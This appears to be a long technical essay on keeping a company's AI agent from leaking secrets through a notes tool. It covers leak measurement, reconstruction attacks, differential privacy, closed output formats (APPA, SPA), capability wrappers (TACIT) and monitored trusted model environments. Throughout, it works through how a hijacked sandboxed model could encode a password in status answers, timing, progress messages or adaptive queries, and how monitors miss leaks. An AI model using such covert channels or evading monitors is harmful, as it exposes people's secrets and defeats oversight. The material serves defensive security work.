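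Newer models may not fix this, because the larger models had the bigger gap within each family that Zahraei and colleagues compared. But the problem arose mainly where a model held a firm belief. Notes about deadlines contain little that a model would disagree with, so the company should expect far fewer errors of this kind.

To check accuracy, a program has to compare the summary's claims with the source. Scores that count overlapping words are a poor substitute. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes an early study in which over 30% of machine-written summaries contained unsupported material and a standard overlap score did not track faithfulness. An accuracy checker has to read the notes, so it must run inside the boundary, and anything it returns to the agent about a rejected summary is also a release.

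Accuracy and secrecy can also conflict. Quoting the notes is the surest way to report them accurately, but a rule against copied passages forbids it. A sandbox could guarantee accuracy alone by returning only exact quotations, or secrecy alone by returning the same sentence every time. The release program provides both, as long as it has no bugs and the staff keep the status lines correct. But the agent never learns that the Ferris contract is off, because that note has no status line.

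## How much a returned value can reveal, and how fixed formats limit it

The release program can't report that the Ferris contract has been cancelled, but a language model could read and understand the note that says so. Suppose the company puts a model inside the sandbox to read the notes, but lets it answer questions about a project only with "on time", "late", "cancelled" or "unknown". An output format that allows only a fixed, finite set of values is called a closed format. The model may misread a note or follow hostile instructions in one, but each answer is still one of four values, which limits how much it can reveal.

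### Measuring a leak by the chance of a correct guess

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), measures a leak by how much it helps an attacker guess the secret in one try. Before seeing any output, the attacker does best to guess the secret's most likely value. Smith calls the chance that this guess is right the secret's vulnerability. For a secret H with possible values h,

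V(H) = max P(h), taken over all h

Once the attacker has seen the output L, the best guess may be different for each possible output l. The average chance of success is then

V(H | L) = the sum, over all outputs l, of max P(l | h) P(h)

Since P(l | h) is never more than 1, each term in the sum is at most V(H). If the program has N possible outputs, it follows that

V(H | L) ≤ N × V(H)

If a program can return N different outputs, seeing one of them raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret at most N-fold. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that increase, so it is at most log₂ N. It is exactly log₂ N if all values of the secret are equally likely and the program uses no randomness.

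In one of Smith's examples, six voters each choose between two candidates at random, so an attacker has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six votes. The published tally for one candidate has seven possible values, from zero to six, and seeing it raises the chance to 7 in 64.

Most earlier work measured leaks with Shannon entropy, which averages over all cases, and Smith shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a tool holds a random 240-bit key. If the key's last three bits are all zero, the tool returns the whole key, and otherwise it returns the number 1. By the average measure, the tool leaks only about 30 bits, although the attacker gets the entire key one time in eight. Another tool always returns the key's last 31 bits. By the average measure, this tool leaks slightly more, although the attacker's chance of guessing the key is only 1 in 2²⁰⁹. By Smith's measure, which is based on the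 chance of guessing the key in one try, the first tool leaks about 237 bits and the second leaks 31.

The same arithmetic shows why a length limit is a weak return clause. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each freely chosen token can carry 17 bits, and a 100-token summary can carry 1,700. A random 40-character key written in base 64, which uses 64 different characters, holds 6 bits per character, or 240 in all, so the summary could hold seven such keys. Even 15 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, can carry 255 bits, which is enough for the whole key.

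An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, so it can raise the chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2²⁴⁰ to only 1 in 2²³⁸, which makes no practical difference.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates of what a tool normally leaks. For example, an honest 100-token summary of the Harlow project reveals nothing about the key. The limits matter when the company can't be sure what determines the output, because an attacker wrote the tool or a hostile note is influencing the model.

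A low limit on how much a returned value can reveal also gives little protection to a small secret. Whether Dana has diabetes is a yes-or-no question, so an answer with two possible values is enough to reveal it.

### How answers add up

Each answer with four possible values can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the key by at most four. After 120 answers, the chance could grow by a factor of 4¹²⁰, or 2²⁴⁰, which is enough to identify the key. This requires well-chosen requests that each obtain two new bits. A hijacked model in the sandbox could provide them by using the four statuses to encode the next two bits of the key. An honest model wouldn't do this, so asking it 120 times whether Harlow is late would produce the same answer each time.

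Smith compares two ways of questioning a program about a secret. Suppose the secret is a six-digit code. If the attacker tests one code at a time, 20 wrong guesses rule out only 20 of the million possibilities. If the program instead reports whether the code is larger than a number the attacker chooses, each answer can halve the possibilities, and 20 answers find the code. A single answer leaks 1 bit in either case. The number of possible outputs therefore sets only an upper limit on how quickly a secret leaks over many requests.

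This table gives the ceiling for several kinds of output and the smallest number of requests that could carry the 240-bit key:

| What one request returns | Ceiling in bits | Requests for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 240 |
| One of four statuses | 2 | 120 |
| One of four statuses for each of 20 projects, in a fixed order | 40 | 6 |
| The same list in any order | 101 | 3 |
| The release program's list: for each of 20 projects, "late" or "on time" and a date in the next year | 190 | 2 |
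| Text of 15 tokens | 255 | 1 |
| Text of 100 tokens | 1,700 | 1 |

The release program's list has room for most of the key, but the program sends none of the key because its code copies only the approved lines. If an attacker had written the program, they could easily have hidden the key in the meeting dates.

The order of a list can carry information too. Twenty projects can appear in 20! orders, which adds 61 bits. Structured formats such as JSON also allow variation in spacing, field order, and whether a number appears as 1 or 1.0. A checker outside the tool should therefore read the values and rewrite them in one standard form before passing them on.

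The company can also limit the number of requests. At one status a day, the key would take 120 days to leak. But if forty staff members each have an agent that may ask once a day, an attacker who controls all forty agents needs only three days. The limit should therefore cover all requests that could reveal the same secret, whoever makes them. Replacing the key every month also helps. If the company allows one answer a day in total, the attacker gets at most 62 bits of each key and still has to guess the other 178.

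*L3M* sketches a more general way to measure what an agent could reveal. It sets a budget in bits for each kind of information, such as payroll data, and counts every file read, tool result and message against it. An agent can't reveal more about the payroll than it has received, so limiting what it receives also limits what it can reveal. The number of bits counted must be at least as large as the information the data could hold, and the size of the data after lossless compression is one safe choice. Reading a 4,000-byte note directly could use up to 32,000 bits of the budget, while a status from the notes tool uses 2. The limit fails if any information reaches the agent without being counted.

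*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) applies a budget to free text. Its ledger records an upper limit on what each answer discloses beyond a public reference, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The median answer was recorded at 10 nats, and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems averaged 52 to 72, though most answers probably disclose less than their limit. The budget has to be tiny to give strong protection. A budget of 4 nats keeps the chance of guessing a six-digit code to 34%, but keeping it to 0.1% requires a budget of only 0.006 nats, less than a thousandth of the figure for the median answer.

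Information can also add up across different tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents working on harmless tasks disclose sensitive conclusions that they could reach only by combining results from several tools. For example, the notes might show that Dana takes a break at eleven every day, and an expenses tool might show regular payments to a pharmacy. A budget for the notes tool wouldn't prevent the agent from combining these facts.

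### Reconstructing individuals from approximate counts

The company might let the agent ask only for statistics, such as how many people mentioned an illness this month, and make each count slightly inaccurate. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker who asks for enough such counts can still work out most of the individual records. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof.

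Suppose there are 20 staff members and the attacker wants to know which of them are ill. The attacker already knows other facts about them, such as their age and department, and can use these to describe any group. The tool answers questions of the form "how many people in this group are ill?", and each answer is off by at most 1, which is 5% of the staff. The attack has three steps:

1. Ask about every possible group. There are 2²⁰, or about a million.
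2. Go through every possible list of who is ill, and discard any list that differs from one of the answers by more than 1.
3. Choose any list that remains.

The true list always remains, so the attacker has at least one to choose from. Any other remaining list is wrong about at most four people. If it were wrong about five or more, at least three of the errors would be of the same kind, such as three ill people whom the list shows as healthy. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly those three people. The true count for that group is 3 and the list gives 0, so no answer can be within 1 of both, and the attacker would have discarded the list. Whichever remaining list the attacker chooses is therefore right about at least 16 of the 20 people, though the attacker doesn't know which four might be wrong.

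If there are n people and each answer is off by at most αn, the attacker gets all but 4αn of the people right, by the same argument. The number of questions doubles with each extra person, so this attack quickly becomes impractical. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to n. It uses randomly chosen groups and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and works if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

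Such attacks also work in practice. Researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems that tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census results.

Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004) that either the number of queries must grow more slowly than the database, or the answers need so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. A large database can allow many queries under such a limit, but a directory of 20 people can allow very few.

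### Differential privacy and its cost for text

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a definition that grew out of Dinur and Nissim's attacks. It limits how much any one record can affect the output. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of notes N and N′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

P(M(N) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(N′) is in S)

If ε is 0, the record has no effect, and the condition becomes noninterference. If ε is small, an attacker learns little about that record, whatever else the attacker knows. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so an operator can cap the total and refuse further requests once it reaches the cap.

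The program can add random noise to a count, with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10. This hardly matters if the company wants to know how many of 5,000 employees mentioned overtime, but it makes a count among 20 people useless.

To apply the definition to summaries, the company has to decide what counts as one record. If a record is a single note, then a summary of that note must come out almost the same when somebody replaces the note with a different one. Suppose the tool only says whether Harlow is late, that fact appears in one note, and ε is 1. If the tool is equally accurate whether the project is late or on time, it can be right at most about 73% of the time, so an agent planning the week would have the wrong status in more than a quarter of cases.

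Longer answers make the problem worse. If 100 tokens share a total ε of 1 equally, the note can change the probability of each token by only about 1% of its value, so the answer would read much like text from a model that had never seen the note. Repetition weakens the protection. If Ben has pasted the same password into 40 notes, the effective ε for the password is 40 times as large.

Differential privacy therefore suits questions about many notes, such as which topics are common across the company, but not a tool meant to report what a particular note says.

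### Errors, timing and other signals

The number N in Smith's limit covers everything the agent can observe, including things that aren't in the returned value.

An error message is one more possible output. If the notes tool can return any of the four statuses or a fixed error code, each reply has five possible values, and the key could leak in 104 requests instead of 120. A free-text error message removes the limit. For example, a tool that can't read a note might quote the line that caused the problem, and that line might contain the password. The tool should send one fixed code to the agent and keep the details in a log inside the sandbox.

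Response time can carry more information than the answer itself. Suppose the agent can distinguish 16 delays. A dishonest tool can combine any of them with any of the four statuses, which gives 64 possibilities, or 6 bits per request. 40 requests could then carry the key. An honest tool can also leak through its timing, because a long note takes longer to read than a short one. To prevent this, the sandbox can hold every answer until exactly 30 seconds after the request and send "unknown" if the tool hasn't finished. This applies Lampson's masking to time, and it makes every request as slow as the slowest one the company wants to allow.

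Someone who can see only the encrypted traffic may be able to tell the status from the size of the message, because "cancelled" is longer than "late". An agent that can read the status learns nothing more from its length. The sandbox can pad every answer to the same size.

MCP also lets a server send progress notifications during a long call. A tool that can send anywhere from 0 to 255 of them can reveal another 8 bits through the number it sends, four times as much as through the status itself. The company can block these messages or have the sandbox send them on a fixed schedule.

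Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much it helps attackers to see more than a model's answers. They attacked seven language models in several ways, including trying to extract hidden instructions. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the model's scores for possible tokens cut this to about a hundred, and seeing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attackers who adapted each query to the previous replies, doubling the information leaked per query roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attackers who didn't adapt gained much less from the extra information. A model in the sandbox should therefore return its status without an explanation or a confidence score, even if these would help the agent.

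Intermediate work can leak a secret even when the final answer does not. *Answer-Only Disclosure* compared its own design with one that sent a local model's drafts to a cloud service. In the second design, the secret code never appeared in the answers, but the drafts exposed it in 5 of the 48 sessions in which the researchers tried to extract it.

### Closed formats in APPA and SPA

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that watching messages alone cannot in general bound how much private information they carry, but that restricting the messages to K possible values limits this information to log₂ K bits.

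Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use closed formats to protect an agent from the data it needs to read. The paper's corresponding author gives an address at the company Archestra. Their starting point is that an agent's label only gets stricter as it reads more. APPA therefore lets the agent send a child to read untrusted data, such as a web page, in its place:

1. The agent, as the parent, fixes the format of the answer before the child sees the data.
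2. APPA starts the child with a copy of the conversation so far and the parent's current label. The child then reads the data, and any new restrictions apply only to the child.
3. The child submits its answer, and ordinary code checks it against the format.
4. APPA gives the parent the checked values and discards the child's conversation.

A format may contain true-or-false values, whole numbers within set limits, decimals with a fixed number of places, and choices from a closed list. It may combine these in lists and records of limited size, but it can't include free text. In the paper's example, a support agent asks its child for a ticket number, a severity and a component from a public issue tracker. A hostile instruction on the tracker page may influence the child, but the format has no field that could carry the instruction to the parent.

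The company could use a format with one field that accepts only its four statuses. A child that reads "Ferris contract cancelled" can return "cancelled", which the release program couldn't do. If a hostile note takes control of the child, the child can return only 2 bits of Ben's password at a time.

The hostile note could also make the child report that Harlow is on time when it is late. The format check would accept this because "on time" is a permitted value. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the operator to decide whether the parent may treat the value as trusted and whether people who couldn't read the source may receive it. Discarding the child doesn't undo its actions. If it has sent an email, for example, APPA keeps a record of the email that later checks can use.

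The researchers tested APPA and several other agents in 6,600 episodes, each a single run of one task. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a security benchmark, and 20 office workflows of their own. In half the episodes, the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in the data. APPA ran with its protections on in 1,320 episodes, and no attack succeeded. Depending on the model and the prompt, it completed 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the office workflows.

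With the protections off, attacks succeeded in 30% to 40% of the office workflows, and the agents completed 90% to 93% of the work. APPA's protection lowered completion of these workflows by only a few percentage points. With the children removed but all the other checks kept, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 57% of the workflows instead of 88%, and still no attack succeeded. In these tests, the children mainly made the agent more useful, because APPA would otherwise have blocked many of the tasks.

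This is good evidence that the design can work, but the 1,320 episodes are repetitions of only 44 tasks, and the researchers designed 20 of those to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. In scoring the episodes, they checked for forbidden effects, such as an email to the wrong person, but didn't measure how much a permitted value revealed about a secret.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) is stricter about what a format check achieves. A planning model writes the complete plan before any tool runs and never sees the results. A separate, quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and its output must fit a declared schema. SPA doesn't treat this output as cleaned, so it keeps all the restrictions of the input, even if it is one of only four values. An operator of APPA can make an exception for such a value, but SPA leaves such exceptions to future work. Unlike FIDES, SPA also covers implicit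 flows, by applying the restrictions on a condition to every step that depends on it.

This strictness reduces how many tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo's tasks, SPA with GPT-5.4-nano completed 53% with the restrictions off and 29% with them on. About half of all runs stopped because a plan broke a rule, typically by using untrusted tool output in an action that required trusted input. Even without the restrictions, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, because planning before reading anything had already stopped nearly all of them, so this test could show little benefit from the restrictions.

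As SPA's rule implies, a closed format limits what the notes tool can release but doesn't authorise the release, so the company still has to decide whether the agent may know a project's status. APPA's guarantees don't cover covert timing channels, and SPA's don't cover side channels in the hardware and software beneath its trusted code.

### What a fixed format leaves out

A closed format can report only what its designer anticipated. If Harlow is waiting for one signature, the agent learns that the project is late but not that a phone call would fix it. The company can add "waiting for a signature" to the list, but only after somebody notices the need. Each added status also increases the amount of information a response can reveal. With 16 statuses instead of four, the responses to 60 requests could reveal the key.

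APPA's treatment of email shows a similar loss. In the benchmark's email tasks, its policy let the agent file messages only as "normal" or "spam", so that no attacker could get a message marked "important". As a result, important messages were also filed as "normal". Any suggestion from the child that a message needed more attention went only into an audit record.

Some tasks need exact wording. In three of the benchmark's tasks on agents' memory, APPA usually failed because its correct answer lacked a phrase the scoring program checked for. The scoring is partly at fault, but someone who asks about a contract's terms for late delivery also needs the clause itself, not a category.

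The agent could write a new format for each question, as the parent does in APPA. This makes closed formats much more flexible, but it also lets a manipulated agent ask whether the first character of the password comes before "m" and keep narrowing it down, as in Smith's example of the six-digit code. For secrets like the password, it is safer for the company to write both the formats and the questions and let the agent choose only the project.

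A bare status also gives the agent no way to check it. If the tool returns the number of the note it relied on, a staff member who doubts the answer can open that note with their own access rights, and the agent never has to see it. With 500 notes, the number adds about 9 bits to each answer, so a hijacked tool could leak the key in 22 requests instead of 120.

No list of answers will cover a request such as "What should I know before I call this client?" Some component inside the sandbox has to read the notes and write the agent a few sentences specific to that request.

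## Relying on a trusted summariser

If the notes tool writes free-text summaries itself, whoever wrote the tool decides what goes into them. The company can instead supply the summariser, a model it chose and configured. The tool then passes the notes to the summariser without reading them, so a malicious tool can't hide the billing password in the output. The summariser does read the password, which makes it part of the trusted computing base, and a hostile note can still influence what it writes.

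### Two models with different rights

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads text that an outsider could have written. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them.

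If Ben asks for a summary of his latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and pass it to the quarantined model to summarise. The controller stores both texts and gives the privileged model only their names, much as FIDES did two years later. The privileged model then uses the second name to have the controller show Ben the summary, so the model that can act on his behalf never reads it. Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check before passing them to the privileged model.

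The summary can still harm Ben. A hostile email could make the quarantined model add a link with private data encoded in its address, or an image that sends the data out as soon as Ben's screen displays it. The summary could also persuade him to paste a block of encoded text into a website. The controller can refuse links and images from unapproved sites, but persuasion is harder to block. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

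The design also has a gap. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to send a colleague the document she requested at their last meeting. The quarantined model has to find the document's name and the colleague's address in the meeting notes, and a hostile line in them could supply a different address. The privileged model would use that address without seeing it. As Willison explains, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) deals with this by turning the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checking the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data goes only to the right places.

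### TACIT: a wrapper the agent can't open

TACIT checks an agent's program before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks data while the program runs. Martin Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL present TACIT in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Instead of calling tools one by one, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3, which TACIT compiles and runs. TACIT is designed on the assumption that the agent's cloud-hosted model could be an attacker. The trusted parts are the compiler, a library of about 1,000 lines, the software that runs the compiled code, and a second language model that runs locally.

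When a program reads a file from a protected folder, the library returns the text inside a wrapper named Classified. The program can store the wrapper or combine it with others, but opening it takes a capability that the agent doesn't have. To work on the text, the program passes a function to the wrapper's map operation, which applies the function to the text and puts the result in a new wrapper.

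A malicious program might supply a function that copies the text somewhere else while it runs. Scala can prevent this because each function's type records which capabilities the function uses. The map operation accepts only pure functions, which use none. They can compute a result, but they can't write a file, contact a server or change anything outside themselves.

```scala
val note  = readClassified("invoice.md")
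val short = note.map(text => text.take(200))
val leak  = note.map(text => { file.write(text); text })
```

The second line keeps the first 200 characters of the note, still wrapped. The third line also tries to write the note to a file. Its type shows that it uses the file, so the compiler rejects the program and none of it runs.

The wrapper also stops the implicit flows that Denning described. To behave differently depending on the password, the program would have to test it, for example by checking whether it starts with a letter. The program can run that test and use the result only inside the wrapper, where it can't do anything that an outsider would notice.

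Some features of Scala, such as unchecked type conversions, would let a program hide the capabilities it uses, so TACIT confines the agent to a subset of the language that excludes them. A function could also fail on purpose and put the secret in its error message. TACIT catches such errors and turns them into ordinary values, which can go in a wrapper like any other result. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the subset that TACIT relies on.

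### Summarising contracts without reading them

The paper's main example is an agent that has to compare confidential contracts and summarise what has changed. The agent must not learn what the contracts say, and nothing written in them may influence it. Its program works like this:

1. It asks the database for two versions of a contract. Each arrives in a wrapper, and the program joins the two into one wrapped pair.
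2. It uses map to run a comparison tool on the pair. The comparison is a pure function, so the compiler accepts it, and the list of differences stays wrapped.
3. It sends the wrapped list to the trusted local model with a request for a summary. This model has no tools and keeps no record of earlier requests. Its summary comes back wrapped.
4. It saves the summary in a protected file or prints it. TACIT prints to two places. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the agent receives only the text "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

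If a contract contains an instruction to email its contents to a stranger, the local model might try to obey and write a strange summary, but it can't send email. The agent can, but it never reads the instruction.

The protection also covers later requests. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that counts the characters, and again only the user sees the number. Odersky and colleagues contrast this with systems that label data at run time, which can no longer track a value once it enters the model's conversation as plain text.

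The types ensure that the call to the local model passes it no capabilities, but whoever runs the model has to make sure that it retains nothing from each contract when it handles the next request.

### TACIT's results

To test the wrapper, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as somebody entitled to them. They ran these 131 trials on each model, once with the wrapper and once without it. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

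| Model | Wrapper | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | On | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Off | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, secrecy depended on the model's caution. Sonnet resisted every injection but gave in to two users who posed as someone with authority. MiniMax followed three injections and revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks. With the wrapper on, the difference between the models disappeared. The trials can't prove that the wrapper never fails, and the researchers designed them around the property it guarantees. The argument from types is stronger evidence, but the trials also show that the implementation worked and that agents could still do their jobs.

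Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, partly because it often ran out of time and partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Writing typed programs did little harm to performance on other benchmarks. On customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, MiniMax dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

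The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces and compared it with CaMeL's published results for the same two models. Each system let through one attack in nearly 2,000 trials. The attack that got past TACIT was a hostile hotel review, which the policy allowed the agent to quote to the user. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four workplaces, including 81% to TACIT's 53% in the office workplace. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed, with CaMeL completing almost none of the travel tasks.

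TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A function inside the wrapper could run longer if the password starts with a letter, and the agent could learn one bit by measuring the delay. TACIT's guarantee also doesn't cover outside commands the agent is allowed to run, such as Git, because the compiler can't check what they do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

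### Who reads the summary

In every TACIT example, the summary goes to the user or to a protected file. This suits part of the notes tool's work. Before Ben calls a client, the agent can have the trusted model summarise the client's notes and show the result on Ben's screen. Ben is allowed to read those notes, so the summary reveals nothing he couldn't already see.

But the company's agent is also supposed to help plan the week, so it has to know what is in the notes. The trusted model could write the plan and show it to Ben, but the agent couldn't then book the meetings, because booking one sends its date and title to a calendar, and the agent holds these only in a wrapper it can't open. Ben would have to copy the details across himself, or the company would have to provide a function that opens the wrapper under set conditions. Odersky and colleagues leave such functions to future work.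 The return clause applies when the agent itself has to read the summary, as it does here, and TACIT handles this case by not releasing the text.

### Trusted capable model environments

Releasing information to an agent resembles an older problem, in which two parties who distrust each other want an answer that depends on both their secrets. They could hire a lawyer who reads both sets of papers, answers one agreed question and reveals nothing else. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose giving the lawyer's job to a language model in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment.

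The parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, the inputs the model accepts and the outputs it may return. The model must retain nothing between requests. Information may enter and leave the environment only by the agreed routes, and the parties must be able to verify this. The model must also be good enough at the task and behave as everyone expects.

For the notes tool, the agreed prompt would stop a manipulated agent from requesting a summary "including how to log in". A hostile note could still change what the summariser reveals, so the release wouldn't be robust against an attacker who can write to /srv/notes.

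Most of the paper's examples return only yes or no. A landlord, for instance, learns from a tenant's camera recordings only whether somebody has badly damaged the building. A regulator learns only whether a business stores customers' data carelessly. Restricting the answers this way provides much of the protection, since even a badly behaved model can reveal only one bit per question. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. They consider this partly unavoidable, because ordinary language is too imprecise to define exactly what the model should compute.

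In another test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, was right only 35% of the time when asked to check whether a graph colouring followed the rules. Current models would do far better, but being better at the task doesn't by itself stop a model from revealing what it has read.

### The first implementation and its leaks

Duddu and He (2026) built the first working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Their version runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that encrypts its memory and shuts out other software, including the operating system. Cryptography could in principle keep the data encrypted throughout the calculation, but it is extremely slow. One system they cite needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 100-token summary would take more than eight hours.

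The hardware keeps outsiders from looking in but doesn't limit what the model writes in its answer, so Duddu and He add three safeguards.

The first step is to train the model to withhold protected details. During training, a search procedure alters the model's internal activity to make it as likely as possible to reveal a given secret. The training then adjusts the model so that it withholds the secret even with those alterations in place. A further term in the training objective keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original.

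This training mainly targets word-for-word leaks. A separate model, the monitor, then checks every answer for protected details in any wording. If it finds none, the system releases the answer unchanged. If it finds any, or if the system can't interpret the monitor's verdict, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without the protected details.

One of their three tests is similar to the notes tool: one party supplies a private document, and others ask questions about it in ordinary language. The table shows the percentage of answers that disclosed a protected detail, whether copied or reworded. Each cell gives the figure for the unprotected model, then after training, then with the monitor and paraphraser added.

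| Model | Ordinary questions | Attacks | Requests to describe or spell out a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1 → 12 → 2 | 100 → 20 → 3 | 64 → 21 → 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 → 6 → 0 | 100 → 12 → 1 | 49 → 34 → 5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0 → 9 → 1 | 59 → 21 → 2 | 66 → 19 → 3 |

Without protection, every attack succeeded against Ministral and Gemma, and more than half succeeded against OLMo, even though the hardware was working perfectly. Training made the models much more resistant to attacks but made leaks more common on ordinary questions. In another test, which required answers drawn from a collection of documents, training raised Gemma's leak rate from 67% to 89% on requests to describe or spell out a secret. The monitor and paraphraser reduced that rate to 5%.

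Whether the remaining leakage is negligible, as Duddu and He call it, depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 46% chance of obtaining at least one protected detail, and one success is enough if that detail is a password.

In the document test, the answers stayed almost as accurate as before but took much longer. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question, the monitor added about 9 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29. An agent that asks for a few summaries a day could tolerate this delay, but one that asks in the middle of every task would become very slow.

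The true leakage is probably higher than these figures, which count only details on a list drawn up beforehand. Duddu and He compiled the list with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, which they set to look for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Those categories don't include Ben's password or Dana's diabetes. If Presidio missed a detail, the training didn't protect it and the monitor didn't look for it.

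The evaluation also left out any question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected detail, which simplifies scoring but removes the hardest cases. For example, the agent needs to know when the Harlow meeting takes place, but Presidio marks dates as sensitive.

Qwen3-8B judged whether reworded answers leaked. It came from a different family than the models that wrote the answers, but it also served as the monitor, so it may have missed the same subtle hints in both roles. Counting only exact copies would avoid this problem but miss other leaks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, checked 200 outputs from attacks on agents by hand. Of the 112 outputs that contained no exact copy of a protected item, 12 still revealed some of the meaning.

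### What attestation proves

The parties in Duddu and He's system can't look inside the protected hardware, so they rely on remote attestation for evidence of what happened there. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes, and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The person checking supplies a new random number for the hardware to include, so nobody can reuse an old signature.

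Duddu and He extend this from the program to each step of its work. For the notes tool, the chain of signed statements would run as follows:

1. This is the fingerprint of the model that ran.
2. These are the fingerprints of the notes it received.
3. That model, given those notes and this prompt, produced this summary.
4. The monitor read this summary and gave this verdict.
5. If the monitor objected, the paraphraser turned the summary into this text.

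Each statement refers to earlier ones, so nobody can swap in a different model or summary without invalidating the rest. In the document test, the signatures added about 0.1% to the running time, plus about a minute at startup to compute the model's fingerprint.

With this evidence, a client could confirm that the company used the agreed summariser and didn't edit its output. But the fourth statement records only the monitor's decision, which may be wrong. If the summary contains the billing password and the monitor misses it, every signature will still be valid. The evidence also can't show that the notes were accurate, or that the company submitted all of them.

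The fingerprints can leak information too. Duddu and He write that a fingerprint reveals nothing about the private text behind it, but this is true only if the text is hard to guess. Someone with the fingerprint of a three-word note can compute the fingerprints of likely notes, such as "Ferris contract cancelled", until one matches. Adding a secret random value to the note before computing its fingerprint prevents this, and Duddu and He mention that precaution for a version that combines many parties' results.

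Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and assuming that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's timing or power consumption. Researchers have done this with several such chips. Shumailov and colleagues add that full verification requires the parties to share the model and all the code around it, which rules out most commercial models. If the company runs the summariser on its own machine for its own agent, it can inspect the setup directly and hardly needs attestation. Attestation becomes useful when a cloud provider runs the summariser or an outsider wants proof.

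### Private details in ordinary summaries

Language models can leave private details in summaries even when nobody is attacking them. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, can be used to test this because Anthropic published its prompts. A small model summarises each conversation, with an instruction to leave out personally identifiable information. Clio groups similar conversations, and a larger model writes a short description of each group. Another model then rates how well each description protects privacy, from 1 to 5, and Clio discards those that score below 3.

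Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran their own copy of Clio on 100 invented medical conversations. With Claude Haiku 3 as the small model, 49% of the first summaries still included the person's disease, 53% the gender and 22% the age. A small Qwen model kept the disease in 73% of cases. These models are small and old, but the instruction may also be part of the cause. Its examples are names, locations and contact details, so a model could reasonably treat a disease as not identifying anyone. The company would face the same problem if it told its summariser to leave out "anything private".

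The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and adds their own conversations to make a group's description reveal what that person discussed. With Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, they recovered the person's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts. With 100,000 conversations they succeeded in only 2% of cases, but the attacker could tell which answers were reliable, and those were all correct. In a separate test, they used invented software requests and obtained a secret API key from 56% of the conversations. The requests included an instruction to keep the key unchanged, which probably made the summariser more likely to keep it.

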